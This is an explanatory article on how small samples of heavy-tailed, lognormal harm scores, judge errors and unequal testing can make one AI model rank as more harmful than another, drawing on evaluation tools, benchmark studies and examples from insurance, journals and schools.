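# Can small samples of heavy-tailed harm scores make one AI model look worse than another?

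## What is compared when AI models are ranked by harm?

AI developers, government institutes and academic groups test large language models for harmful behavior and often publish the results as rankings. They usually give every model the same prompts, score the outputs for harm and average the scores. A widely used model writes millions of outputs a day, but the average comes from a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand. Sampling matters most when a small fraction of outputs causes most of the harm, because the average then depends on whether the sample happens to include any of those outputs. A test can then rank two models in the wrong order even if every score is correct.

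Suppose that models A and B are identical. An evaluator draws five outputs from each and scores every output for how harmful it is. Model A's scores are 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 2.4 and 5.0, which average 1.86. Model B's are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 and 48, which average 10.5. B ranks as more harmful, with more than five times A's average, because of the one output that scored 48. B's other four scores average 1.1, well below A's average. A second run of the same test could just as easily rank A as more harmful.

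### From prompts to a ranking

Real tests have more steps, and each step can change the result. In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a testing tool called Petri. A researcher writes a scenario in plain language, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge, the language model or classifier that assigns harm scores, then reads the transcript and rates it on traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a later comparison in which two auditors each ran 181 scenarios once, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored every transcript from 0 to 1, for 1,086 scores per model, and the published charts show the averages with 95% confidence intervals. The sample of each model's behavior is the 362 transcripts, not the 1,086 scores, because all three judges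 scored the same transcripts.

Anthropic warns that these scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because their absolute size depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behavior, which is "largely arbitrary". The gaps between models can be small. In the first Petri release, which tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, beating GPT-5 "by a slight margin". Anthropic called these results very provisional. Petri has since been part of the alignment assessment of every new Claude model. On its automated behavioral audit, Anthropic ranked Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date and described the later Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression".

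The choice of judge can affect a harm score as much as the choice of model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers (the judge plus its instructions, scale and threshold) and ran every combination on 13 open models. One set of prompts produced an unsafe rate of 97% with its own scorer and about 12% with another benchmark's. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one mid-ranked model, fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Sampling did not cause the differences between scorers, because all of them were applied to the same stored responses.

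By contrast, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harmful requests in Bengali, found almost identical rankings when a second judge model re-scored all 15,822 responses, with a rank correlation of 0.981. The results are compatible because the Bengali study replaced only the judge model, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell replaced the whole definition of what counts as unsafe.

A judge can also create a difference between equal models by making different mistakes on each. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case in which two systems each give in to half of all harmful requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from either one. If α is the true rate, the measured rate will on average be

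(share of harmful outputs the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In this example, the measured harm rates are 46% and 60%, although both systems produce harmful outputs half the time. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The 14-point gap comes from these differences in the judge's errors rather than from sampling, so judging ten times as many outputs would leave the gap unchanged and only make the wrong answer look more certain.

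### What a ranking can be about

Statisticians call the number a test produces an estimate, and the true quantity it is meant to approximate an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare two models' scores are comparing estimands, with the scores as evidence, and that a comparison is only as good as the match between the two estimands. Harm has at least four candidate estimands, and the ten scores of models A and B show how much they can differ.

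Mean harm per output is the natural choice if harms add up across users, because multiplying it by the number of outputs gives the total harm. By that measure, B looks far worse. Median harm, the level that half of all outputs exceed, describes the ordinary output, and here A looks slightly worse, at 1.1 against B's 0.9. The harm rate is the share of outputs that the judge marks as harmful, regardless of severity. If any score above 2 counts as harmful, A and B tie at two out of five. An evaluator who fears a single catastrophe may care only about the worst output, which scores 48 for B and 5 for A. None of these is the correct estimand in general, so readers can't really check a ranking without knowing which one it uses.

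Some evaluators use a measure that falls between the mean and the single worst case. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported both the mean and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score within a chosen fraction of the worst outputs, here 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463, but a higher CVaR, 3.78 against 3.50, so the order of the two models depends on the measure used. Either gap may not be real, however. Abhishek and colleagues could not distinguish some neighboring models on CVaR, and they recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them strictly.

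A comparison of harm must also specify the population of scenarios it covers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about the wider universe is inconclusive, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Likewise, a claim about harm in these 181 scenarios needs less evidence than a claim about harm when a model is in use.

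### The lognormal distribution

The mean and median differ in the example because the scores are skewed, with most low and a few very high. The standard model for such data is the lognormal distribution, which describes positive values whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its two parameters are the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of those logarithms. The mean sets the general level of the values, and the standard deviation, called the log-spread here, sets how far apart they lie.

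Lognormal values arise when many independent causes multiply. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, illustrate this with four dice. The sum of the four numbers has a symmetrical distribution, but their product bunches at the low end with a long right tail. In their simpler example, doubling a value of 10 adds 10 but halving it removes only 5, so repeated doublings and halvings stretch the high side more than the low side. On a logarithmic scale, the two steps are equal. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a normal distribution, so the product is roughly lognormal.

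The damage from an answer to a dangerous question might depend on how fully the AI model complies, how accurate the answer is and how usable it is, with each factor scaling the others up or down. This is a reason to consider a lognormal distribution for harm scores, but it isn't evidence that the distribution fits. Motulsky and colleagues point out that a lognormal variable can never equal zero and that ratios between its values must be meaningful. Whether measured AI harm scores meet these conditions is an empirical question.

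Four formulas describe the distribution:

- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)
- mode, the most common value = exp(μ − σ²)
- CV² = exp(σ²) − 1, where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean

The median does not depend on σ at all, while the mean grows with the exponential of its square. Setting μ = 0 fixes the median at 1 and shows what the log-spread does alone:

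| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Mode | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| CV | 1.31 | 7.32 |
| Share of outputs below the mean | 69% | 84% |

Two models with these log-spreads would tie on median harm, but one would average about four and a half times as much harm per output as the other. This difference would not show in the more harmful model's ordinary outputs, because with σ = 2, the 16% of outputs that score above the mean account for 84% of the harm.

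The scores of models A and B are plausible draws from the distribution with σ = 2. If both models' scores do come from it, both have a true mean of 7.39. A's sample average of 1.86 is far below that, and B's 10.5 is above it. About one output in 38 scores 48 or more, so roughly one in eight samples of five contains such a score. Discarding it as an outlier would be a mistake. GraphPad's *Key facts about the lognormal distribution* warns that outlier tests built for the normal distribution will probably flag the highest few values of a lognormal sample, even though they are a normal part of it.

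### Three meanings of "artifact"

A sampling artifact is an apparent difference between models that comes from how many outputs the evaluator drew, or which ones, rather than from the models themselves. People use the term for three different things, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

B's result was due to random noise, because one sample happened to include a severe output and the other did not. If two identical models are ranked on the same number of outputs, each has the same chance of coming last. The standard error of an average (the typical size of its random error) is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of outputs, so the noise shrinks as the samples grow, though slowly when the CV is large.

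The average of a small sample from a right-skewed distribution also usually falls below the true mean. Fleming (2008), in *Yep, We're Skewed*, an article for insurance actuaries, gives the example of yearly hurricane losses in Miami. In most years the loss is zero, but a rare disaster pulls up the long-run average. An observer with only a few years of records will probably underestimate the risk. Fleming calls this shortfall a "downward bias", although the sample mean is unbiased in the technical sense.

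An estimate is unbiased if its expected value, the average it would have over endless repetitions of the test, equals the estimand. The average of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the true mean, no matter how skewed the scores are or how small the sample is, but it can still be too low most of the time. For example, if a test uses only one output from a model with σ = 2, the score falls below the true mean of 7.39 in 84% of tests. Those low scores average about 1.4, while the 16% above the mean average about 39. Weighted by how often they occur, the two groups average exactly 7.39, but an evaluator who runs the test once gets a single score, which is usually too low.

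The typical sample mean is the median of the averages that repeated samples of the same size would give. For lognormal scores, it is below the true mean by an amount that depends on the log-spread and the sample size. A and B have the same log-spread and sample size, so the shortfall is the same for both and cannot by itself favor either model.

A comparison becomes biased in the strict sense when it uses a summary whose expected value changes with the number of outputs. The highest score in a sample is such a summary, because the worst of 500 outputs from a model will on average be more harmful than the worst of five. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in research on jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A published comparison had reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for one technique and 31% for another. The researchers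 had sampled 392 responses to each request with the first technique and kept the most promising one, but sampled only one response with the second. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the first technique's lead could have come from the extra attempts alone.

The same thing would happen to A and B if an evaluator gave one of them a single attempt per request and the other 392. Adding more requests would not help, because the two figures would converge on different values. Whether the higher figure is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. It is badly biased upward as an estimate of how often one attempt succeeds, but it may be a sound estimate of what a persistent attacker achieves in 392 attempts, provided that the other model's figure also allows for 392.

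## What does a small sample do to the average of lognormal scores?

A single lognormal score falls below the true mean with probability exactly Φ(σ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is because the logarithm of the true mean is μ + σ²/2, which lies σ/2 standard deviations above μ, the center of the bell curve that the logarithms of the scores follow. The formula gives the 69% at σ = 1 and the 84% at σ = 2 in the earlier table, and 98% at σ = 4.

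The shortfall arises because a small share of outputs supplies much of the mean. In any lognormal distribution, half of the mean comes from scores whose logarithms lie more than σ standard deviations above the center. At σ = 1, those scores make up 16% of outputs, and a sample of ten will usually include at least one. At σ = 2, they make up 2.3%, and about 80% of samples of ten include none.

When the log-spread is very large, even a huge sample can miss the rare, very large draws that account for much of the mean. In the blog post *the random variable that was always less than its mean…* (Xi'an, 2016), the statistician Christian Robert plotted the averages of a million lognormal draws for increasing values of σ. The averages fell so far below the true mean that he first suspected the code, but it was correct. At σ = 6, half of the mean comes from about one draw in a billion, so a sample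 of a million has roughly one chance in a thousand of containing any of those draws.

### From one score to many

Nobody has found an exact formula for the distribution of a sum of lognormal values, so people approximate it. The usual method, the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, treats the sum, and so also the average, as if it were lognormal. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) traces the method to R. I. Wilkinson's work at Bell Labs in the 1930s and to Fenton's 1960 paper.

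Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, explain why it is reasonable to guess that the average of lognormal scores is itself roughly lognormal when the spread is moderate. The average of one score is just that score, so it is exactly lognormal. The average of a very large number of scores is close to normal with a small spread, and a narrow normal distribution is almost indistinguishable from a narrow lognormal one. Averages over sample sizes in between may therefore be nearly lognormal too.

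The calculation takes three steps. If single scores have true mean m and coefficient of variation CV, then:

- The average of n independent scores also has mean m, and its coefficient of variation is CV/√n.
- If that average is lognormal, the variance of its logarithm is s² = ln(1 + CV²/n).
- The median of a lognormal distribution is its mean times exp(−s²/2), so the typical sample mean is m/√(1 + CV²/n).

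The chance that the average falls below the true mean is Φ(s/2), the same formula as for a single score with s in place of σ. At σ = 1, where CV² is 1.72, the results are:

| Outputs in the sample | Typical sample mean, as a share of the true mean | Chance that the average is below the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 69% |
| 10 | 92% | 58% |
| 100 | 99% | 53% |

So at σ = 1 the shortfall is small after ten outputs and negligible after a hundred. The typical sample mean is close to the true mean when n is many times larger than CV², and far too low when n is much smaller. CV² grows very fast with the log-spread, from 1.72 at σ = 1 to 54 at σ = 2 and about 8,100 at σ = 3, so a hundred outputs are plenty at σ = 1 but far too few at σ = 3.

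### Where the approximation fails

The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation gets worse as the spread grows. Romeo and colleagues used simulations to check its formula for the most likely average, m/(1 + CV²/n)^(3/2), which is the peak (mode) of the distribution of averages, not its median. The formula was off by at most about 30% for σ up to 1.25. At σ = 1.5, the error reached 61% in samples of four.

Fleming's insurance simulations go further, to a CV of 10 (σ = 2.15). With 500 values per sample, the most likely average was 85% of the true mean. With 10,000, it was 96%. *We're Skewed*, the 2007 version of the same work, also tabulates smaller samples. The table below compares these results with two formulas. The last column uses the formula that Romeo and colleagues built for wide spreads, m × exp(−1.5σ²/n^0.585).

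| Values per sample, CV = 10 | Most likely average in Fleming's simulations | Fenton-Wilkinson | Wide-spread formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37% | 9% | 35% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% | 63% |
| 500 | 85% | 76% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |

The simulated figures are a little rough because the peak of a simulated distribution is hard to locate. The 2007 version's table implies 83% and 95% in the last two rows. The wide-spread formula still clearly does better here, which is surprising because Romeo and colleagues derived it partly by guesswork and, in their own word, "wildly" dropped a term that gave the wrong answer for large samples.

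Fenton-Wilkinson errs in opposite directions at sample sizes of 500 and 10,000 because it matches only the mean and variance of the average. With a CV of 10, about half of the variance in scores comes from the highest-scoring outputs, which are about one in 115,000. A sample of 500 has less than a 0.5% chance of containing one. The averages of nearly all samples of 500 therefore vary much less than the variance suggests, and they cluster closer to the true mean than the approximation predicts.

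For samples of 10,000, the Fenton-Wilkinson curve understates the skewness of the average. Skewness measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetrical distribution. A lognormal distribution with a CV of 10 has a skewness of 1,030. Averaging n values divides the skewness by √n, so the average of 10,000 has a skewness of 10.3, while the curve has a skewness of only 0.3. Because the true distribution of the average is far more lopsided, its peak is further below the mean than the curve's.

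In *Estimating the mean of a small sample under the two parameter lognormal*, Hingley (2018) simulated a million samples of two values each from a lognormal distribution with a true mean of 1 and σ² = 3. Instead of matching the variance of the sample averages, Hingley found a lognormal curve that closely followed their histogram. The curve's mean was 0.733, which is 27% too low, because it missed rare, very high averages that raise the mean but hardly affect the histogram's shape. When the distribution is wide, a single lognormal curve can describe the usual averages or preserve the true mean and variance, but it can't do both well.

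Dramatic false rankings come from the rare high averages, and published findings on how accurate Fenton-Wilkinson is for these averages seem to conflict. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* reports that, compared with a rival method by Schwartz and Yeh, it is more accurate in the upper tail than near zero. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) finds that it "severely underestimates the extreme right tail". Both can be true because the first paper compares two approximations, while the second concerns sums so extreme that a single term usually accounts for them.

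That second point gives a simple way to check the size of the error. Suppose an evaluator averages 500 outputs with a CV of 10 and wants to know the chance that the average is more than five times the true mean. The most likely cause would be a single score at least 2,000 times the true mean. The chance of a score that high among 500 outputs is about one in 1,000, but the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation gives only about a one in 29,000 chance of such an average.

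### How many outputs are enough?

The average of n lognormal scores is usually close to the true mean once n is well above exp(σ²/2), but its random errors follow a normal distribution only when n is above exp(2σ²). These rough thresholds are translated from *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018), which states the result for a physics model in which the spread and the number of terms grow together.

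| | Average usually close to the true mean | Errors roughly normal |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | above about 2 outputs | above about 7 |
| σ = 2 | above about 7 | above about 3,000 |
| σ = 2.15 (CV = 10) | above about 10 | above about 10,000 |

These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates, and near the first one the average can still be well below the true mean. Exactly at that threshold, the average tends toward half of the true mean. For σ = 2, this suggests that a typical sample mean from seven outputs is around 50% of the true mean. The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation gives 34%, so it exaggerates the usual shortfall at this spread. The wide gap between the two thresholds matters more in practice. With σ = 2 and several hundred outputs per model, the average can usually be about right while its errors are still far from normal, which is a problem for the standard confidence interval.

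Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, reached the first threshold in a different way. They studied a simulation method that averages very uneven weights, and proved that the sample size it needs depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For lognormal weights, their formula again gives exp(σ²/2), up to a factor that grows with σ. They also conclude that variance is a poor guide to accuracy when the tail is long. At σ = 2, a calculation based on variance would require many more than 54 outputs before the average could be trusted at all, although the average is often roughly right with far fewer.

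An evaluator also has to estimate the coefficient of variation (CV) from the same small sample. In Fleming's 2007 simulations with a true CV of 10, the most likely measured CV was only 3.67 in a sample of 500 and 6 in a sample of 10,000. Using a measured CV in the formulas will therefore usually make the sample look more adequate than it is.

### The most likely average is not the expected average

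Fleming's two versions report the same simulations but describe them differently, and the difference matters for whether small samples are biased. The 2007 version states that the expected value of a sample average lies between the distribution's mode and its true mean, and that it is near the mode for small samples from a skewed distribution.

The sample mean is unbiased because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whatever the shape of the distribution. If each of n outputs has an expected score of m, their total has an expected value of n × m and their average has an expected value of m.

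Fleming's simulations were sound, but they measured the most likely sample average rather than the mean of the sample averages. For each sample size, Fleming generated 500,000 sample averages from a distribution with a mean of 1,000 and recorded which interval of width 5 contained the most of them. The mean of all 500,000 averages would have been very close to 1,000 for every sample size.

The claim about the most likely average is correct, and so is the warning that most samples give averages that are too low. At a CV of 5 with 25 values per sample, about 67% of Fleming's averages fell below the true mean. The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation gives 66%, so it is accurate here even where it misplaces the peak. The remaining third of the averages were far enough above the true mean to balance the low ones, and one in 20 was more than 2.25 times the true mean. The 2008 version uses "most likely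 value" throughout, which fixes the main error.

This mistake would affect anyone who followed Fleming's 2007 advice to multiply a sample average by a correction factor, the true mean divided by the most likely average. For a CV of 10 and 500 values, the factor is 1.21. The uncorrected average is unbiased, so the corrected one would be 21% too high in expectation. The correction would bring the average closer to the truth in many samples, but in the few that contain an extreme score, it would make a large overestimate even larger.

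Insurers often drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. Jeng's *On Small Samples and the Use of Robust Estimators in Loss Reserving* shows that on skewed data this trimmed average is biased, meaning its expected value differs from the true mean. But the paper also finds that in small samples the trimmed average has a smaller mean squared error than the plain one, because it varies less.

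### Two identical models

Two identical models with equal sample sizes are equally likely to have the higher average harm score and look worse, because swapping their names changes nothing about the test. This is exactly true for any sample size and any spread of scores, even if both models answer the same prompts. The chances can be unequal if the sample sizes differ, and with many models, each has less than an even chance of looking worst.

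The correction factor from the previous section would not help here either. Two models with the same spread and number of outputs would get the same factor, so their order would not change.

With one output from each model at σ = 2, both scores fall below the true mean in 71% of tests. In all of those tests, the model that looks worse has the more accurate score, because the higher score is closer to the true mean. The other model looks safer only because its output was even less representative.

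Neither model is systematically disadvantaged, but the gap between their averages can be large. *Two indicators rule them all* (Shen, Yang and Wu, 2023) used the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation to compare the average citation counts of papers from different journals. If both averages are lognormal, the logarithm of their ratio is normal, which makes the chance of any given gap easy to calculate. The predictions agreed closely with data from 30 medical journals when ten papers from each were averaged. This is encouraging for scores with moderate spread, but none of the journals had a CV above 1.7, so the test provides little evidence about harm scores with much heavier tails.

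For two identical models, the logarithm of the ratio of their averages has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s√2. The table gives the ratio of the higher average to the lower one.

| Spread and sample size | Ratio exceeded in half of tests | Ratio exceeded in one test in ten |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, 10 outputs per model | 1.46 | 2.5 |
| σ = 1, 100 outputs per model | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| σ = 2, 1 output per model | 6.7 | 105 |

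With ten outputs per model at σ = 1, an evaluator should expect one of two identical models to look at least 46% more harmful than the other in half of all tests. The typical sample average falls only 8% below the true mean, so noise between the models is a much bigger problem than this shortfall. With a hundred outputs per model, the median gap drops to 13%, which is still larger than many of the differences between neighboring models in a ranking.

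The last row of the table is exact, because a single score needs no approximation. For wide spreads and more than one output, Fenton-Wilkinson tends to overstate the typical gap and understate the rare, very large gaps. The example of models A and B, with σ = 2 and five outputs each, can be checked without the approximation. In 22% of such tests, exactly one model will get at least one score of 48 or more, and that model will almost always rank as more harmful.

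## When does the effect favour one model over another?

Two identical models have equal chances of looking worse only if the evaluator tests them equally. If one model's average is noisier than the other's, the odds shift, because a noisy average of lognormal scores usually falls further below the true mean than a steady one. For two models with the same true mean, the formula that Shen and colleagues used to compare journals reduces to

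chance that model A has the lower average = Φ((s_A² − s_B²) / (2√(s_A² + s_B²))),

where s² = ln(1 + CV²/n) is the variance of the logarithm of each model's average. A model's s² is larger if its scores are more spread out or if the evaluator has fewer of them, and the model with the larger s² looks safer more often than not. The formula relies on the Fenton-Wilkinson approximation, so its results are approximate unless each model has only one score.

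### Unequal sample sizes

Suppose an evaluator scores 10 outputs from one model and 1,000 from an identical one. The model with 10 outputs has the lower average, and so looks safer, in about 58% of tests at σ = 1 and roughly 74% at σ = 2.

The less tested model looks worse less often than it looks safer, but by a larger margin on average. Both models' averages are unbiased, so the expected difference between them is zero, and the rarer result must have larger gaps. At σ = 1, the less tested model's average is lower by about 27% of the true mean in the tests where it looks safer, and higher by about 38% in the tests where it looks worse. At σ = 2, the average gap is roughly three times as large when it looks worse as when it looks safer.

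A single output can produce such a gap. At σ = 2, about 6% of samples of ten contain an output that scores more than 20 times the true mean, which is enough to lift the sample's average above twice the true mean. In a sample of 1,000, a single output would have to score more than 2,000 times the true mean to do the same, and only about one sample in 1,300 contains such an output.

*Impact Factor volatility to a single paper* (Antonoyiannakis, 2019) applies the same arithmetic to scientific journals, whose impact factor is the average number of citations to their recent papers. If a journal with N papers and an average of f publishes one more paper with c citations, the average changes by (c − f)/(N + 1). In one example, journals of different sizes average three citations per paper, and each publishes a paper that collects 100. The average rises by 63% at the journal with 50 papers and by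 0.06% at the one with 50,000. An uncited paper would lower the 50-paper journal's average by only 2%. At 818 of 11,639 real journals, the most cited paper raised the average by more than a quarter. A harm score that can't go below zero behaves the same way, because one severe output can raise the average much more than one harmless output can lower it.

Public rankings test models unequally. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. The same tenfold imbalance would matter more in a harm ranking, because one severe output can move a harm average further than a single win, loss or tie can move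 a rating.

### Unequal spread

Even with equal sample sizes, a test can favour the model whose harm varies more. Suppose two models have the same true mean, but one has σ = 2 and the other σ = 1. If one output is drawn from each, the model with σ = 2 looks safer 75% of the time (an exact figure). Its median score is only 14% of the true mean, compared with 61% for the other model, because more of its harm comes from rare outputs that probably won't appear in the test. The advantage shrinks slowly as the samples grow. The more variable model still looks safer in about 72% of tests with ten outputs from each model, and in more than 60% with a hundred from each.

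A wide spread can also hide a real difference. If the two models had the same median score instead, each would be equally likely to look worse in a test of one output per model, even though the one with σ = 2 does far more harm on average.

We can realistically expect models to differ in this way. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared the severity of errors from 21 open-weight models, using 10,000 questions. It measured each model's tail slope, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had clearly different tail slopes even when the paper matched the models on accuracy. That count was based on human consensus about severity, and it fell to 31 when language models were the judges. Error severity is not the same as harm, but the result is a good reason not to assume equal spread by default.

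#### The matchmaking paradox

An extreme version of this effect comes from a puzzle about sex surveys. In 1989 a *Nature* editorial reported that men averaged 11.0 heterosexual partners in a lifetime and women 2.9. A reader, S. J. Gurman, objected that each partnership involves one man and one woman, so the two totals must match. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the averages must match too.

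Sokolov and Eliazar (2009), in *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws*, asked whether sampling alone could create a gap between two groups. They modeled two groups of equal size in which each link connects one person in the first group to one person in the second, so the true average number of links per person is the same in both. Within each group, the number of links per person follows a power law, a distribution in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, and extreme values are more common when it is lower.

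If a survey samples m people from a group of M, and α lies between 0 and 1, the typical sample mean is approximately

true mean × (m/M)^(1/α − 1).

For a survey of 1% of each group, this gives 32% of the true mean in a group with α = 0.8 and only 1% in a group with α = 0.5. Although the two groups have the same true average and the same number of people surveyed, the group with the broader distribution will typically have a far lower survey average. Sokolov and Eliazar also proved that the sample mean remains unbiased. With α = 0.5, only about 6% of such surveys give an average above the true mean, but those averages are high enough to balance the rest.

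The paradox occurs only when the tail index is below 1 and the sample is a small fraction of the population. With an index below 1, the mean would be infinite in an unlimited population, and it is finite only because the population is finite. According to Sokolov and Eliazar, the systematic shift disappears when the index is above 1, but this applies to large samples. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of the power law behind the "80/20" rule, which has an index slightly above 1 and 92% of its values below the mean. The average of a handful of draws from it would still usually be below the true mean.

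The original puzzle does not meet the first condition, because later studies of heterosexual populations found tail indices above 1. The gap between men's and women's answers must therefore have another cause.

Lognormal harm scores do not meet this condition either, because a lognormal distribution has a finite mean. The effect has the same direction, but its size depends on the number of outputs sampled rather than the fraction of all outputs sampled. A million outputs would be ample to estimate the mean of lognormal scores with σ = 2. For scores with α = 0.5, the mean of a million outputs sampled from a billion would typically be a thousandth of the mean of all billion.

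### Choosing the worst of many models

Ranking many models adds another source of error, because readers pay most attention to the models that come first and last. Even if all the models are identical and the evaluator tests them equally, the highest average will probably be too high. The following table shows the typical gap between the highest and lowest averages when identical models with σ = 1 have 50 scores each.

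| Identical models in the ranking | Highest average divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

With 20 models and 50 outputs per model, the worst-ranked model typically averages about 39% above the true mean and the best-ranked about 30% below it, a ratio of 2.0. With 200 outputs per model, the ratio would fall to about 1.4. These figures assume that the models' scores are independent. If all the models answer the same prompts, and some prompts provoke severe outputs from every model, the averages will rise and fall together and the gaps between them will be smaller.

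In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error on 14 capability benchmarks. When models are equally good, sorting by score puts the lucky ones at the top, so the top scores are too high and the bottom scores too low. In a ranking by harm, a higher average is worse, so sorting exaggerates the harm of the last-place model and understates that of the first-place model.

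To estimate how much the top score is inflated, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark and ranked the models again. They recorded how far the winner's score on the small set exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scaled this excess down to match the full number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and results for 173 models, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

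They also checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. In their theory, the inflation among equally good models is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. All of these scores have fixed limits, so no single task can dominate an average. Harm scores with no upper limit can produce much larger errors in the same number of tests.

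Singh and colleagues entered one model in Chatbot Arena twice, under two names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the published margins of error, about 20 points on either side of each rating, but a company could still have benefited from it by withdrawing the lower result, as some companies were allowed to do. A developer could make a model look safer in the same way. If it tested 20 equally harmful versions on 50 outputs each and published only the lowest average harm score, that score would typically be about 30% below the model's true average.

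When the true differences between models are large compared with the noise, the same model would come last in almost any sample, so sorting the models by score adds little error. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of 13 models, for example, Gemma-2-IT stayed among the three safest when the prompts and scorers changed. Mid-ranked models moved much more, so a difference of several places between them may mean nothing.

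### Small samples at both ends of the ranking

If the evaluator tests some models much less than others, the less tested ones tend to take both the best and the worst places, because their averages vary more by chance. The standard error of an average of n independent scores is the standard deviation of one score divided by √n, so a model with 10 outputs has ten times the standard error of an identical model with 1,000.

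*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people ignored this rule. For almost 600 years, officials checked the English mint by weighing about 100 coins together, and allowed the batch to be off by 100 times the tolerance for a single coin. Random errors in 100 coins add up to only about ten times the error in one, so a dishonest minter could cheat and still pass the check. Wainer also describes how the American counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, with small populations.

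The best-known case is the American movement for small schools. Its supporters had noticed that small schools were unusually common among the top performers, and by 2001 the Gates Foundation had given about $1.7 billion to education projects, many of which promoted smaller schools. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools and nine of the 50 worst were among the smallest 3%, compared with the one or two from each group expected by chance. In the eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better on the whole. In 2005, the foundation moved away from splitting up large schools.

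North Carolina paid bonuses to the schools whose scores improved most. Alex Tabarrok noted in a letter on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005) that schools in the smallest tenth had won the highest honors 27% of the time, compared with about 1% for schools in the largest tenth, and that the worst results also came from the smallest tenth. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, concluded that rewards or penalties for extreme scores mostly affect small schools and give large ones little incentive. A rule that penalized the AI model ranked worst for harm would likewise mostly affect models with few test results.

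Real schools differ in quality, so these cases mix luck with true differences. Learning Machines' *The Most Dangerous Equation, or Why Small is Not Beautiful!* removed those differences by simulating 1,000 schools whose pupils all came from the same distribution of ability. Half of the schools had 50 pupils and half had 1,000. The 50 best schools and the 50 worst were all small.

That simulation used a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, so small schools appeared equally often at the top and bottom. Citations are heavily skewed, as harm scores may be, and the pattern for journals differs between the two ends. In *Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem* (2018), Antonoyiannakis ranked 8,825 journals by their average citations. Small journals, with up to 2,000 papers in two years, took all of the top 100 places and all of the bottom 1,315. The top 100 is weak evidence, because about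 99% of the journals were small and an all-small top 100 would occur by chance about three times in ten. The bottom 1,315 is stronger evidence, because chance alone would have put about 15 of the roughly 100 mid-sized journals there, but none was.

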